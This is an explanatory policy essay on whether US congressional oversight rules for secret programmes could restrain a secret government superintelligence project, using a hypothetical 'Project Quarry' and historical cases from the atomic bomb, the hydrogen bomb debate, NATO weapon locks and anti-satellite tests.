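# Whether legislative oversight of secret national AI programmes can constrain a race to build superintelligence

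## How a legislature oversees a secret programme

Legislative oversight is the supervision of a government by the elected assembly that passes its laws and approves its spending. Most of it takes place in public. But governments keep some programmes secret, including some for weapons, satellites and surveillance, and a legislature can supervise these only through a few committees that meet in private. The United States has unusually detailed written rules for this, so its Congress is a useful example.

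The same rules would apply to a secret AI programme, which is a state-run or state-directed AI project whose existence, purpose or progress is classified. The hardest programme to oversee would be a secret attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. (Since September 2026 the US executive branch has used "Super Intelligence" as its official name for all AI, a much wider category.) Oversight is even harder if a rival state is also trying to build superintelligence. In a race, each state speeds up its project for fear that another will finish first, and a legislator who asks for delay has to respond to the accusation that delay helps the other side.

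### Why governments classify programmes

Governments keep programmes secret mainly to stop an adversary from learning something it could copy or defeat. American officials classify information at three levels, according to the harm a leak would do. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) says that a leak of Confidential information would damage national security, a leak of Secret information would damage it seriously, and a leak of Top Secret information would do exceptionally grave damage. The agency that originates the information picks the level, so the executive mostly decides what is secret.

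A special access programme, or SAP, is a classified programme open only to people individually admitted to it, whatever clearance they hold. Under the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024), officials may use one when the threat to particular information is exceptional and ordinary security is not enough, or when a statute requires it. An AI project could easily qualify, because a trained model is a very large file of numbers, and a rival who stole the file would have the model without the work of developing it. A state may also want to hide how far its project has got, to avoid alarming a rival if it is ahead or encouraging one if it is behind.

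Secrecy can harm the programme itself. In 2008 the House intelligence committee complained that excessive classification of a national cyber security programme was hindering the partnership with industry that the programme depended on. The complaint appears in the Federation of American Scientists' note *HPSCI*. An AI project that needed private companies' chips and engineers would face the same difficulty.

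### What a legislature can do about them

A legislature's main power over a secret programme is control of its money. In the US, one law permits a programme (authorisation) and another funds it (appropriation). The sums for secret programmes go into a classified annex. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) discloses only one total, a request of $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program. The details are in a secret schedule, which would still have the legal status of public law if the bill were enacted. Any senator may read the schedule, subject to the committee's rules, but none has to before voting.

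Defence money works in a similar way. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) counted $89.9 billion for "classified programs" in the 2025 defence request, or 10.6 per cent of its discretionary total, but notes that the count may miss secret programmes that are not labelled as classified. The Department of Defense's *Exhibit R-1 FY 2026 President's Budget* (2025) gives classified programmes a single line in the research budget, worth about $43.9 billion. The name on an account also does not always show who will spend the money. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pass-Through and Classified Spending* puts the part of the Air Force department's 2027 budget that goes straight through to other agencies at $52.3 billion. The whole 2027 request for research, development and testing is $343.7 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026),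 so a secret project costing $10 billion a year would be about 3 per cent of it.

Congress can deny funds for an intelligence activity, and the agency is then barred by law from spending money on it. Congress can also release money in stages, which legislators call fencing. In the same 2008 dispute over access to secrets, the House committee proposed limiting spending on covert action to 25 per cent of the allotted sum until all its members had been briefed on all covert actions.

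The other tools are prohibitions, compulsory reports, closed hearings, subpoenas for testimony and documents, and audits. The most important auditors are the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, and the inspectors general, who investigate the departments they sit inside. A single bill can use several of these tools. The bill that the Senate committee reported in August 2026 would forbid intelligence agencies to support certain hacking operations by private groups, and would require the Director of National Intelligence to report any novel use of AI before an agency deploys it. In the accompanying text, the committee also orders an audit of how well the agencies help vet visa applicants.

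Of these tools, a prohibition or a refusal of funding binds the executive, while a report or a hearing only gives legislators facts that they may or may not act on.

Oversight depends partly on who may see classified material. Members of the House must swear a secrecy oath before they see it, but senators do not have to. The Congressional Research Service explains that each member of either chamber may normally have two personal aides with clearances (senators on a few committees may have three), and that a House member's personal aides cannot hold the clearance for the most sensitive intelligence. The committees' own staff therefore do most of the detailed reading.

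### What the intelligence committees must hear

The House and Senate each have a select committee on intelligence. Under the U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions*, the president must keep both "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones that an agency expects to begin. The agencies must also hand over material on request and report illegal activity promptly.

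That duty is strong, but it has two weaknesses. First, the same provisions make clear that an activity can start without the committees' approval. Second, under the U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*, officials owe information only so far as is consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources, methods and other exceptionally sensitive matters. Congress tried to limit this exception by adding that nothing in the chapter authorises anyone to withhold information on the ground that telling the committees would itself be an unauthorised disclosure. The two provisions are in tension, and an administration that wants to withhold information can still appeal to "due regard". The House committee responded in 2008 that the duty to report "is not negotiable", which suggests that some officials had been contesting it.

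Covert action has stricter rules. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines it as activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. The procedure runs as follows:

- The president must first make a finding, a written decision that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency the writing can follow within 48 hours. A finding cannot approve something already done, and it cannot authorise a breach of the Constitution or of any statute.
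- No agency may spend money on the action until the finding exists.
- The president must report the finding to both intelligence committees before the action begins.
- In extraordinary circumstances the president may instead tell only the Gang of Eight: the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The president must give written reasons, and must tell the other committee members that a finding exists, with a general description.
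- After 180 days the president must either open the finding to the full committees or write down again why not. Nothing limits the number of renewals.

As a last resort, the president can act without notifying the committees in advance, but must then inform them "in a timely fashion" and explain why they were not told beforehand.

These rules would cover less of an AI project than one might expect. Training a model on American soil does not in itself influence conditions abroad, so it would not be covert action and the Gang of Eight rule would not apply. Secretly sabotaging a rival's data centres probably would be covert action, unless lawyers classed it as traditional military activity, which the definition excludes. Under this rule, the eight leaders might therefore learn of an attack on a rival's project without having been told about their own country's project.

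### Special access programmes and the waiver

If the Pentagon ran the project, the relevant law would be section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. It concerns the defence committees, meaning the armed services committees and the defence appropriators of both chambers. Congress passed the first version in 1987 and has since added to it. In its present form the secretary of defence owes these committees several things:

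- Notice of any new SAP, followed by a wait of 30 days before the programme may begin.
- A report by 1 February each year on new SAPs, with the reason for each designation, an estimate of total cost, and a list of existing programmes with similar technology or a similar mission.
- A report by 1 March each year on every SAP in the budget, with a brief description, milestones, past costs, and estimated costs for the current year, the budget year and four years more.
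- Fourteen days' warning, in ordinary circumstances, before a change in a programme's classification.

According to an editorial note to the section, the requirement to submit annual reports in February and March ended on 31 December 2021, under a general law that repealed old reporting duties. Unless a later statute has revived the requirement, any such reports are now a matter of custom. The practice does seem to continue, since the Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) still makes officials responsible for contributing to SAP reports for Congress. There is no such note for the 30-day rule.

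Special access programmes (SAPs) have different degrees of secrecy (Federation of American Scientists, 2013). The government admits that acknowledged SAPs exist but classifies the existence of unacknowledged ones. Both kinds go through normal reporting to Congress. A few unacknowledged programmes become waived SAPs when the secretary of defence decides that including certain information in the reports would harm national security and waives the requirement to include it. The secretary must decide each case separately and give the omitted information, with a justification, to the chair and senior minority member of each defence committee.

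The Federation counts eight such people, a different group from the Gang of Eight. The current statute lists three panels in each chamber (armed services, appropriations, and the defence subcommittee of appropriations), which makes twelve posts, though one person may hold more than one. By either count, a waiver leaves oversight of the programme to about a dozen people at most, instead of whole committees.

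### An imaginary project, from creation to first budget

Suppose that in the spring of 2027 Pentagon officials decide to train a very large AI model in secret and call the effort Project Quarry. The under secretary for research and engineering proposes a special access programme, the department's lawyers review the plan, and the deputy secretary approves it on 1 June.

Under normal reporting, the defence committees receive notice that day through the Pentagon's central SAP office, which handles contact with Congress on these programmes and records what it has received. Members of the defence committees have access to all SAPs except waived ones, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of a 2012 Air Force instruction. They can now call officials to a closed hearing and ask what Quarry is for, but they have no veto. If nobody acts, work can lawfully begin on 1 July.

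Quarry has no budget line of its own yet. Its managers must either use money that Congress approved for a broader purpose or ask for a reprogramming, which moves approved funds from one purpose to another, usually after notice to committees. The spending bills for the coming year are normally still in progress in June, so members of a worried committee could act early by writing a restriction on Quarry into the classified annex.

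Otherwise the first full account arrives on 1 February 2028, in the report on new programmes. The president's budget for fiscal year 2029 comes out at about the same time. The public version doesn't name Quarry, whose funding is part of a line marked "Classified Programs". On 1 March the defence committees get the annual report with Quarry's milestones and its costs for several years ahead. In the spring and summer the armed services committees decide whether to authorise Quarry, and the appropriators decide how much money to give it. Both chambers then vote. Members outside the defence committees may ask to see the details, but they need the Pentagon's agreement, and it must first consult the chair and senior minority member.

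The new fiscal year opens on 1 October 2028. On this calendar, Quarry has run for fifteen months before it spends any money that Congress voted specifically for it, and the wait could be longer because Congress often finishes its budgets late. Fifteen months matters little in the life of a bomber, but it could be most of an AI race.

With a waiver, the secretary of defence would instead send Quarry's details, and the reason for the waiver, only to the committees' chairs and senior minority members in June 2027. The other members would hear nothing in June, February or March. An earlier Department of Defense directive also allowed the committees' staff directors to be told. As worded, the waiver power does not cover the 30-day wait, so someone must still notify "the defense committees" before work starts. If only the leaders may know that the programme exists, that notice presumably goes to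 them and counts as notice to every member.

Quarry still needs money, and the leaders are the only legislators who can judge the request. Their colleagues vote for a total that includes it. A senior minority member who thinks the project reckless can object to the secretary or bargain with the chair over the sum, but taking the matter to the full committee would reveal a programme whose existence is secret. Other members are unlikely to hear of it another way, since Pentagon rules restrict who may discuss it. Aftergood (2011) reported Air Force guidance under which employees were "strictly forbidden" to brief members of Congress or their staff on a SAP without the central office's approval.

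The Pentagon is only one possible home for Quarry. The audience in Congress would change with the address.

| Where the project sits | Who must hear before it begins | Wait | Room for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense | Defence committees | 30 days | Waiver: details go only to chairs and senior minority members |
| An intelligence agency | Intelligence committees, both appropriations committees, four congressional leaders | No fixed period, but notice must precede both creation and spending | No waiver for a new programme |
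| Most other departments | Committees with jurisdiction over the department, congressional leaders, and the two general government oversight committees | 30 days | Waiver: details leave the report but still go to the same committees |
| Anywhere else in government, including at the president's direction | Four congressional leaders | 30 days, and no spending before a briefing | None stated, but only four people hear |

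The second row covers controlled access programmes, the intelligence agencies' equivalent of SAPs. In December 2024, Congress added the ban on spending before notice. The last row is a rule Congress passed in 2022 for sensitive programmes that no other law covers. It closes a large gap, since a president could otherwise have put a programme in a part of government with no reporting duty. But it requires the president to notify only the two party leaders in each chamber, who have many other responsibilities, and not any committee that specialises in defence, intelligence or technology.

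Two committees can also each see only part of a programme. In its August 2026 report, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence said it remained concerned about "siloes" between military and intelligence special access programmes that impede oversight. The committee was writing about space, but an AI project with a military sponsor and an intelligence customer would fit the description. All these rules apply to government programmes, including contractors' work inside special access programmes. A company that builds a powerful model with its own money and lets officials use it later may never trigger the rules.

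### What "constrain" can mean

A legislature can constrain a project in three ways. It can make the project safer, for instance by requiring outside testing before Quarry's managers train a larger model. It can slow the project by withholding three-quarters of the money until the tests are complete. Or it can stop the project by refusing the money or forbidding the work.

Making a project safer, slowing it and stopping it overlap, because serious safety tests take time and so delay the work. They should still be treated as separate goals, since success at one can work against another. A committee that secures good safety tests may barely slow the project, and may even protect it by giving doubtful colleagues a reason to keep voting for it. Legislators who fear a rival can accept many safety rules without feeling that they have given anything up. Slowing the project means accepting a risk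 of losing the race, and stopping it means trusting that the rival will stop too, or that losing is better than what the project might produce.

Congress and other legislatures have dealt with secret programmes since the atomic bomb. Those cases can be compared with each other and with Quarry using four questions.

1. Did the government tell the legislature? It matters how many members heard, and whether they heard before or after the money was gone.
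2. Could the legislature check what it heard? Checking by evidence, and not by assurance, that a project is what its managers say it is goes by the name of verification. A briefing from the programme's own director is not verification.
3. Could the legislature stop the work? A legal power to cut off funds counts for little if members do not know what to cut, or if the executive can carry on under another name.
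4. Did the rival's conduct change?

The fourth question differs from the others because a legislature has direct power only over its own state. Congress can close an American laboratory, but it cannot order a foreign one to grant access or publish its budget, and foreign officials can ignore its summons. It can influence a rival's programme only indirectly, by restraining the American one. The rival must then notice the restraint, believe that it is real and will last, and decide that slowing down is wiser than using the time to get ahead.

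## The atomic and hydrogen bombs: Congress shut out, then let in

From 1942 to 1945 the US Army built the atomic bomb with money that almost no legislator knew was for a bomb. From 1946 to 1977 a committee of eighteen members of Congress had a legal right to know nearly everything about the nuclear weapons programme, and it used that right vigorously. Many of the same scientists and laboratories worked in both periods, so comparing them gives some idea of how knowledge changes a legislature's behaviour. The wartime arrangement is relevant today because people in Washington have called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI.

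### How the Army paid for the bomb

An Army engineering district ran the Manhattan Project under General Leslie Groves. By the end of the war, he and his staff had spent about $2.2 billion, including hundreds of millions on unproven processes, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Robert Patterson (1945), the under secretary of war, told his chief, Henry Stimson, that the project's money came from the budget of the Army Corps of Engineers and from an account called "Expediting Production", which Patterson himself supervised. When the War Department wanted more money, he and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, testified to a House appropriations subcommittee in closed session. They mentioned the project "in a general way" and said that it accounted for the large requests.

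By 1944 officials feared that Germany might be moving faster and that money borrowed from other purposes would no longer be enough, so they decided to ask congressional leaders to fund the bomb directly. Catie Edmondson, a New York Times reporter who pieced the episode together from diaries, memoirs and Army records, describes it in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. Stimson took Marshall and Vannevar Bush, a leader of wartime research, to meet the leaders of the House, and a separate meeting followed for the Senate. One senator was invited by telephone an hour beforehand and instructed not to tell even his staff where he was going. The officials asked the leaders to hide the money and discourage questions about it.

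Congress then approved $800 million under the heading "expediting production". Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found that nobody had asked about the item. By her count, seven or eight of the 531 members knew what the money was for. A 1961 history by Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, describes a smaller group, the four chairmen of the appropriations and military affairs committees.

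### What an outsider could find out

Two legislators outside that circle came close to the secret. One was Senator Harry Truman, who chaired a committee that looked for waste in war spending. The committee decided to inspect a plant at Pasco, Washington, where the Army was making plutonium. The War Department refused, and in 1943 Stimson asked Truman to take the matter on trust. Truman dropped the investigation, as the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* recounts. He learned what the plant was for only after Roosevelt's death in April 1945 had made him president. A briefing paper from that time, *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945), put the force of each bomb at 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT. Less than four months after Truman took office, US forces dropped the first one on Hiroshima.

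The other was Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House subcommittee for military appropriations. Engel toured Army sites at his own expense to look for waste, and became suspicious of the one at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, because the Army would not let him in. Patterson talked him out of a visit in early 1944. In February 1945, when the War Department needed to move more money into the expediting account, Patterson told another House subcommittee that the project had already cost $1.2 billion and declined to answer several further questions. Engel was furious and threatened to demand an investigation. The House was due to debate the subcommittee's report within days, so Patterson and Groves went to see Engel.

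By his own account, Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that he did not know what the project was. He vouched for it by saying that Bush, Groves and the country's most capable industrial companies were involved. Most of the conversation was about land, housing and roads. Engel's colleagues suggested giving him a rough breakdown of those costs, and Patterson recommended this to Stimson, believing it would "satisfy" Engel "for the time being".

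A determined member could therefore discover whether the Army had overpaid for a road in Tennessee. He could not ask whether the bomb would work, whether the country should want it, or whether Germany was really building one. (An equally determined member looking at Project Quarry, the imaginary AI programme of the previous section, might learn the price of the land under the data centre.)

The few leaders who knew the purpose were not much better able to judge the project. Elmer Thomas, one of the senators at the 1944 meeting, wrote in his memoir that he had never heard of fission. Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, had never heard of Bush. They could have refused the $800 million, but they had no staff or outside expert to consult, and the case for urgency depended on a claim about Germany's progress towards a bomb that they could not test. In late 1944, American investigators who followed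 the Allied armies into Europe found that the claim was wrong and the Germans were nowhere near a bomb, but the work in Tennessee, Washington and New Mexico went on at full speed.

Engel eventually got to visit Oak Ridge with a few others. Roosevelt approved the trip, and Truman had to approve it again after Roosevelt died. Groves later wrote that the visitors were so impressed that they asked whether he needed more money. Edmondson advises caution with Groves's stories, and she found no record of what Engel thought of the visit.

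The secrecy worked better against Congress than against the Soviet Union. Officials who wrote the project's internal history in 1944 wrongly believed they had kept foreign spies from learning much (Aftergood, 2014, *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*). In a companion article, Aftergood (2014) reports that the project generated more than 1,500 leak investigations. He also traces several practices of later secret programmes to it, including hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress.

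### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Once the bomb was public, Congress had to decide who would control atomic energy. The War Department, now led by Patterson, backed a bill that would have kept the military in charge. Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, led a special committee that wrote a civilian alternative, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946. The Atomic Energy Act created the Atomic Energy Commission, five civilians who would run the programme, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee it. Each chamber supplied nine members of the Joint Committee, no more than five of them from the same party.

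Green and Rosenthal suspected that the wartime arrangement had served as a model, since it had shown that a few legislators could keep a secret. The powers were very different, though. The Congressional Research Service describes them in detail:

- The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", the same phrase that now governs what the intelligence committees must hear. In 1954 Congress extended this duty to the Defense Department's atomic work and ordered every other agency to supply whatever atomic information the committee requested.
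- Every bill on atomic energy went to the committee. No other permanent joint committee of modern times has had the power to write legislation. It could send near-identical bills to both chambers, and if the chambers still disagreed, the negotiators came from the committee itself.
- It employed about twenty staff, when the law limited most committees to four professionals and six clerks. It could also borrow experts and facilities from the agencies that it oversaw.
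- From 1951 some decisions had to lie before the committee for a waiting period, often 30 days, before officials could act. The first to do so were exchanges of secret atomic data with other countries. Congress could block an action during the wait, a procedure known as the legislative veto.
- The committee's senators held the hearings on nominees to the commission. John McCone became its chairman in 1958 only after he had assured them that he shared the committee's view of how to run it.

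Access gave members an advantage over the rest of Congress as well as over officials. Stuart Symington served on the Senate Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where they were, and found out after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971. The Joint Committee also insisted on hearing about decisions before they were made, and often settled policy with the commission before any bill existed. Green and Rosenthal called it "probably the most powerful congressional committee in the history of the nation", and later writers have mostly agreed.

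Reformers have often wanted to copy the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The CIA's *The Precedent of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* records that Senator Mike Mansfield urged a similar committee for intelligence in the 1950s. The commission that investigated the 11 September attacks suggested the same in 2004, but Congress did not act on it. An exact copy is no longer possible, because the committee had a legislative veto, which the Supreme Court ruled unconstitutional in 1983. Legal powers would also not be enough on their own. The committee had most of its powers from the start, yet Green and Rosenthal found that it was fairly passive from 1947 to 1949. It became assertive in late 1949, during the debate over the hydrogen bomb.

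### The hydrogen bomb decision

On 23 September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb, about three years earlier than Western intelligence had expected. American scientists had been thinking since 1942 about a much more powerful weapon, which they called the "Super". An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms. The Super would use an atomic bomb to start fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. After the Soviet test, Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, sent his colleagues a memorandum about the Super. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) wrote that he believed this memorandum had started the debate. The commission asked its scientific advisers whether it should begin an all-out effort to build the weapon.

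Eight of these advisers met on 29 and 30 October under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They unanimously opposed a crash programme, partly on technical grounds (General Advisory Committee, 1949). An atomic bomb would probably have to ignite tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen made in reactors, and the tritium would then have to ignite the deuterium. Only a full-scale explosion could show whether a design worked, and finding a design that worked might take many tests. If ignition worked, however, designers could make the bomb as powerful as they liked by adding deuterium, which was cheap.

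The other part was moral and political. Six of the eight wanted the United States to promise unconditionally never to build the weapon. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted it to invite other nations to join a pledge. None of them opposed nuclear arms in general, and the same report called for more work on tactical atomic weapons and urgent studies of how to produce more bomb material.

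McMahon, who now chaired the Joint Committee, led the campaign on the other side with William Borden, a young lawyer and former bomber pilot who ran the committee's staff. They knew the advisers' thinking first-hand. The two committees had met in April 1949, and Borden told Oppenheimer afterwards that the meeting had been "highly successful", according to *Notes for Chapter Eleven* of Brotherhood of the Bomb. McMahon also toured the laboratories at Los Alamos and Argonne and the plutonium works at Hanford before he wrote to Truman in November. His letter, *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*, replies to the advisers almost point by point.

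| Point at issue | The advisers | McMahon |
|---|---|---|
| Would it work, and when? | A better than even chance within five years, with a concerted effort | Success "highly probable", perhaps in early 1952 |
| Did the country need it? | Existing atomic bombs could answer a Soviet Super about as effectively | Matching one Super that destroyed 1,000 square miles would take about 143 atomic bombs |
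| What would the Soviet Union do? | An American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and restraint might set an example | The Soviet Union was surely working on it already, and "disarmament by example" was appeasement |
| Could a pledge work? | Fermi and Rabi: instruments would very probably detect a rival's test | Small reactors could make tritium in secret, and news of a test would come too late |
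| Was it immoral? | It would kill civilians on such a scale that it might become a weapon of genocide | One large explosion was no worse than many small ones that did the same damage |

The dispute about a pledge matters most for any attempt to restrain two rivals at once. Fermi and Rabi thought an unenforced promise could be safe because a cheat would have to test its weapon and the United States already had enough atomic bombs to retaliate. McMahon answered that learning the Soviet Union had nearly finished would be of little use if America was far behind. His answer is weaker if the advisers were right that a workable weapon might need many tests, because the first test would then give some warning. But he had a fair point that the pledge was inconsistent with American policy, because it had no provision for inspection and the United States had insisted since 1946 that controls on atomic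 weapons needed it.

McMahon came closer on timing. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952, three years after the debate. He was partly lucky, because the design both sides had in mind in 1949 turned out not to work, and Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a better one in 1951. The committee had far more access than the wartime leaders, but it could not check a forecast about physics that nobody had done yet.

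Both sides wanted to inform the public. The advisers asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement, and McMahon urged Truman to explain the weapon in a speech to the United Nations. But the argument stayed mostly inside the government, and Congress as a whole did not vote on whether to build the bomb.

Truman was under pressure from several directions. The Atomic Energy Commission's members conceded in a memorandum to him that they could not finally resolve the question themselves (Atomic Energy Commission, *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, 1949). The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) advised that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon. McMahon was so insistent that Truman complained of "being blitzed" (History Today, *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*). David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, had strong reservations (Nuclear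 Museum).

On 31 January 1950 President Truman announced that work on "the so-called hydrogen or super bomb" would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control (Truman, 1950, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*). His letter to Lilienthal the same day was more cautious than McMahon would have liked. In it he ordered the commission to find out whether the weapon was feasible, and left the commission and the Defense Department to decide the scale and pace of the work together (Truman, 1950, *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*).

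The Joint Committee clearly pushed for speed on the hydrogen bomb, and its privileged access gave its chairman, McMahon, figures to support his case. One political scientist whom the Congressional Research Service quotes credited the committee with the decision to build the bomb, but this probably overstates its role. With the Joint Chiefs in favour and a Soviet atomic bomb in the news, Truman might well have decided the same way without McMahon.

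Herbert York, a physicist who had directed a weapons laboratory, reviewed the episode in Scientific American in 1975, after the advisers' report became public. His article, *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, concluded that the advisers' opposition now appeared "basically correct". Soviet physicists had begun their own work before Truman's announcement, tested a bomb with some fusion fuel in August 1953, and tested a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955. Nobody can know whether American restraint would have slowed them or given them a lead, and the committee's pressure for speed made it less likely that restraint would be tried.

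### Locks for the weapons in Europe

The committee's best-known contribution to safety came a decade later. By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons at bases across Europe for its own forces and its NATO allies. The law required Americans to keep possession of the weapons, but some allied aircraft stood ready on runways with American bombs aboard.

The committee questioned officials about this in closed session on 2 February 1960. According to Ramey's *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, a well-informed story appeared in a New York newspaper the next morning, and President Eisenhower discussed the issue in public the same day. In November and December five members, led by Chet Holifield, a California Democrat, visited more than fifteen nuclear sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. They took an atomic energy commissioner, and consultants from the Los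 Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories helped prepare the report.

Holifield sent President Kennedy the findings less than four weeks after the inauguration. In his letter (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1961), he warned of accidental or unauthorised explosions under a "fictional" system of custody, criticised the missile bases in Italy and Turkey, and reported that the Defense Department had failed to give the committee the information the law required. The committee had discovered that failure by inspecting, which neither Truman's investigators nor Engel had been able to do when it mattered.

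To fix this, Harold Agnew of Los Alamos, one of the committee's consultants, suggested during the trip that each weapon have an electronic lock, with Americans holding the master control. Holifield later told General Lyman Lemnitzer in a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that American custody had been a "token", and that the members had worried about sabotage, seizure of a weapon or a "Colonel's Revolt" in an unstable country. The committee members discussed the idea with the Atomic Energy Commission, whose laboratories quickly developed the device. Engineers came to call it a permissive action link.

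According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy halted further shipments of weapons to allies until there were plans for the locks, and he wondered whether the existing arrangements were legal. By 1 May 1962 he had decided to resume the shipments, as officials told the committee in the *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962). On 6 June, in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), he ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those in American hands. The order said the commission would need extra money, and the request to Congress came to $23.3 million.

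The committee had wanted locks on weapons that allies might get at, but it then tried to limit its own reform. In September 1962 Holifield told Lemnitzer that locks on American ships, and on weapons wholly in American hands, were unnecessary and might cause delay in a war, and Lemnitzer agreed. Kennedy's staff seem to have worried more than the committee did that an American officer might fire a weapon without orders.

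This is the clearest case so far of legislators making a secret programme safer. Holifield naturally told the story to the committee's credit, but the order of events supports him: the inspection came first, then the letter, then the halt and the locks. It was also an easy kind of success, because the locks protected against accidents, allies and rebels, and so did not depend on anything the Soviet Union did. The plan for locks also removed the reason for withholding weapons from allies, so making each weapon safer helped the government to send more of them.

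### Did knowing more make the programme faster?

These episodes suggest that informed overseers make a secret programme safer but also faster. Green and Rosenthal took a similar view, concluding that under ordinary committees the country would almost certainly have spent much less on atomic energy and developed less advanced technology. The Joint Committee urged a "willing but cautious" commission to expand its work, ignored budget ceilings that ruled out projects it liked, and later used its bills to start projects the executive opposed. It also had a reputation for rescuing the first nuclear submarine, the Nautilus, from hostile admirals.

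A sceptic can reply that information had little to do with it, because the committee was captured by the nuclear programme. Its members shared what Green and Rosenthal called a "positive sense of mission" about nuclear power. Many came from the armed services committees, and they could serve on the Joint Committee without giving up any other seat, so enthusiasts could easily join and stay for decades. Symington was shocked by how close the committee was to the people it oversaw, and especially by the influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. Craig Hosmer, another member, complained in 1960 of a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the commission. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster" for the nuclear industry.

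Borden's later career also supports the sceptic. In November 1953, a few months after he left the committee's staff, he wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer, the hydrogen bomb's most prominent critic, was probably a Soviet agent. The letter led to hearings that ended Oppenheimer's access to secrets and his government career.

But "captured" suggests that the agency controlled the committee, and much of the evidence points the other way. McCone had to accept the committee's views to get his job. Strauss, who chaired the commission from 1953, withheld some of his advice to Eisenhower from the committee, fought with it for years, and declined a second term. The committee also obstructed executive plans it disliked. In 1960 it objected so strongly to putting American nuclear rockets on British fighters that officials set the idea aside. An appraisal by the State Department's Office of Special Assistant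 to the Secretary for Atomic Energy Matters (1961) treated the report on Europe as a serious problem for the department.

The committee was independent of officials but shared their goal. It would fight over who controlled the weapons and how safely they did so, but showed little interest in whether there should be fewer of them.

Knowledge of a weapons programme does not by itself make people want to speed it up. The General Advisory Committee's members knew at least as much about the hydrogen bomb as McMahon did, and they wanted to stop it. The Joint Committee had the same right to information in 1948 as in 1950, but it was passive in 1948 and pressing for speed two years later, after the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. Information made the Joint Committee effective, but its members' convictions and their fear of a rival determined what it pushed for. Ignorance does not slow a programme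 down either, since the Manhattan Project raced ahead while almost all of Congress knew nothing about it.

If the same holds for AI, the choice of members could matter as much as their access. A committee of legislators who already want to win the race would probably improve Quarry's security and testing, but it would also object if the next model were late.

Another weakness of the Joint Committee was its secrecy towards the rest of Congress. In the 1962 session Holifield told Lemnitzer that most of Congress wrongly believed the law on custody was being obeyed. He felt the committee could not keep faith with its colleagues if it let them go on believing this. But he said so behind closed doors, and in the same meeting he assured Lemnitzer that the committee had handled the matter "on a completely secret basis". The committee's eighteen members had learned enough to correct the Pentagon,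 but they could not easily appeal to the other five hundred members of Congress without giving up the discretion that had won them access.

Doubts about reactor safety and the spread of nuclear weapons grew in the 1970s, including among some of the committee's own members. These divisions weakened the committee's authority. In 1973 Dixy Lee Ray, the new head of the commission, reorganised its staff without the committee's consent and got away with it. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and the Joint Committee in August 1977. Newspapers reported that liberals in the Democratic majority wanted to slow the growth of nuclear energy and give more weight to public health and non-proliferation. They broke up the best-informed committee Congress had ever had and divided its work among several ordinary ones. Congress limited nuclear testing in 1992 through open votes on a spending bill.

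## Anti-satellite and nuclear tests that Congress stopped

The 1992 vote had a precedent in December 1985, when Congress barred the Air Force from testing a new missile against satellites unless the Soviet Union resumed tests of its own anti-satellite weapon. The two measures are the strongest examples of a legislature holding back a military technology that a rival also had. In both, Congress refused to pay for tests unless another state conducted its own.

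Both programmes were far more public than Project Quarry would be. Some details were classified, but newspapers covered the tests and members of Congress debated them openly.

### The missile and the Soviet offer

Both superpowers had worked on anti-satellite weapons since the 1950s. The main Soviet weapon was a spacecraft carrying explosives. It entered its target's orbit, came within tens of metres and blew up. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A History of Anti-Satellite Programs* (2012) lists about twenty tests between 1963 and 1982. The United States had retired an older system with nuclear warheads, and in 1978 the Pentagon told the Air Force to produce a replacement. An F-15 fighter would climb to high altitude and release a two-stage missile, and a small vehicle at its tip would home in on the satellite's heat and destroy it by collision. Hitting a satellite this way was harder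 than drifting up beside it, but an F-15 could fly to meet its target, while Soviet crews had to wait six hours on average for a satellite's orbit to pass over their launch site.

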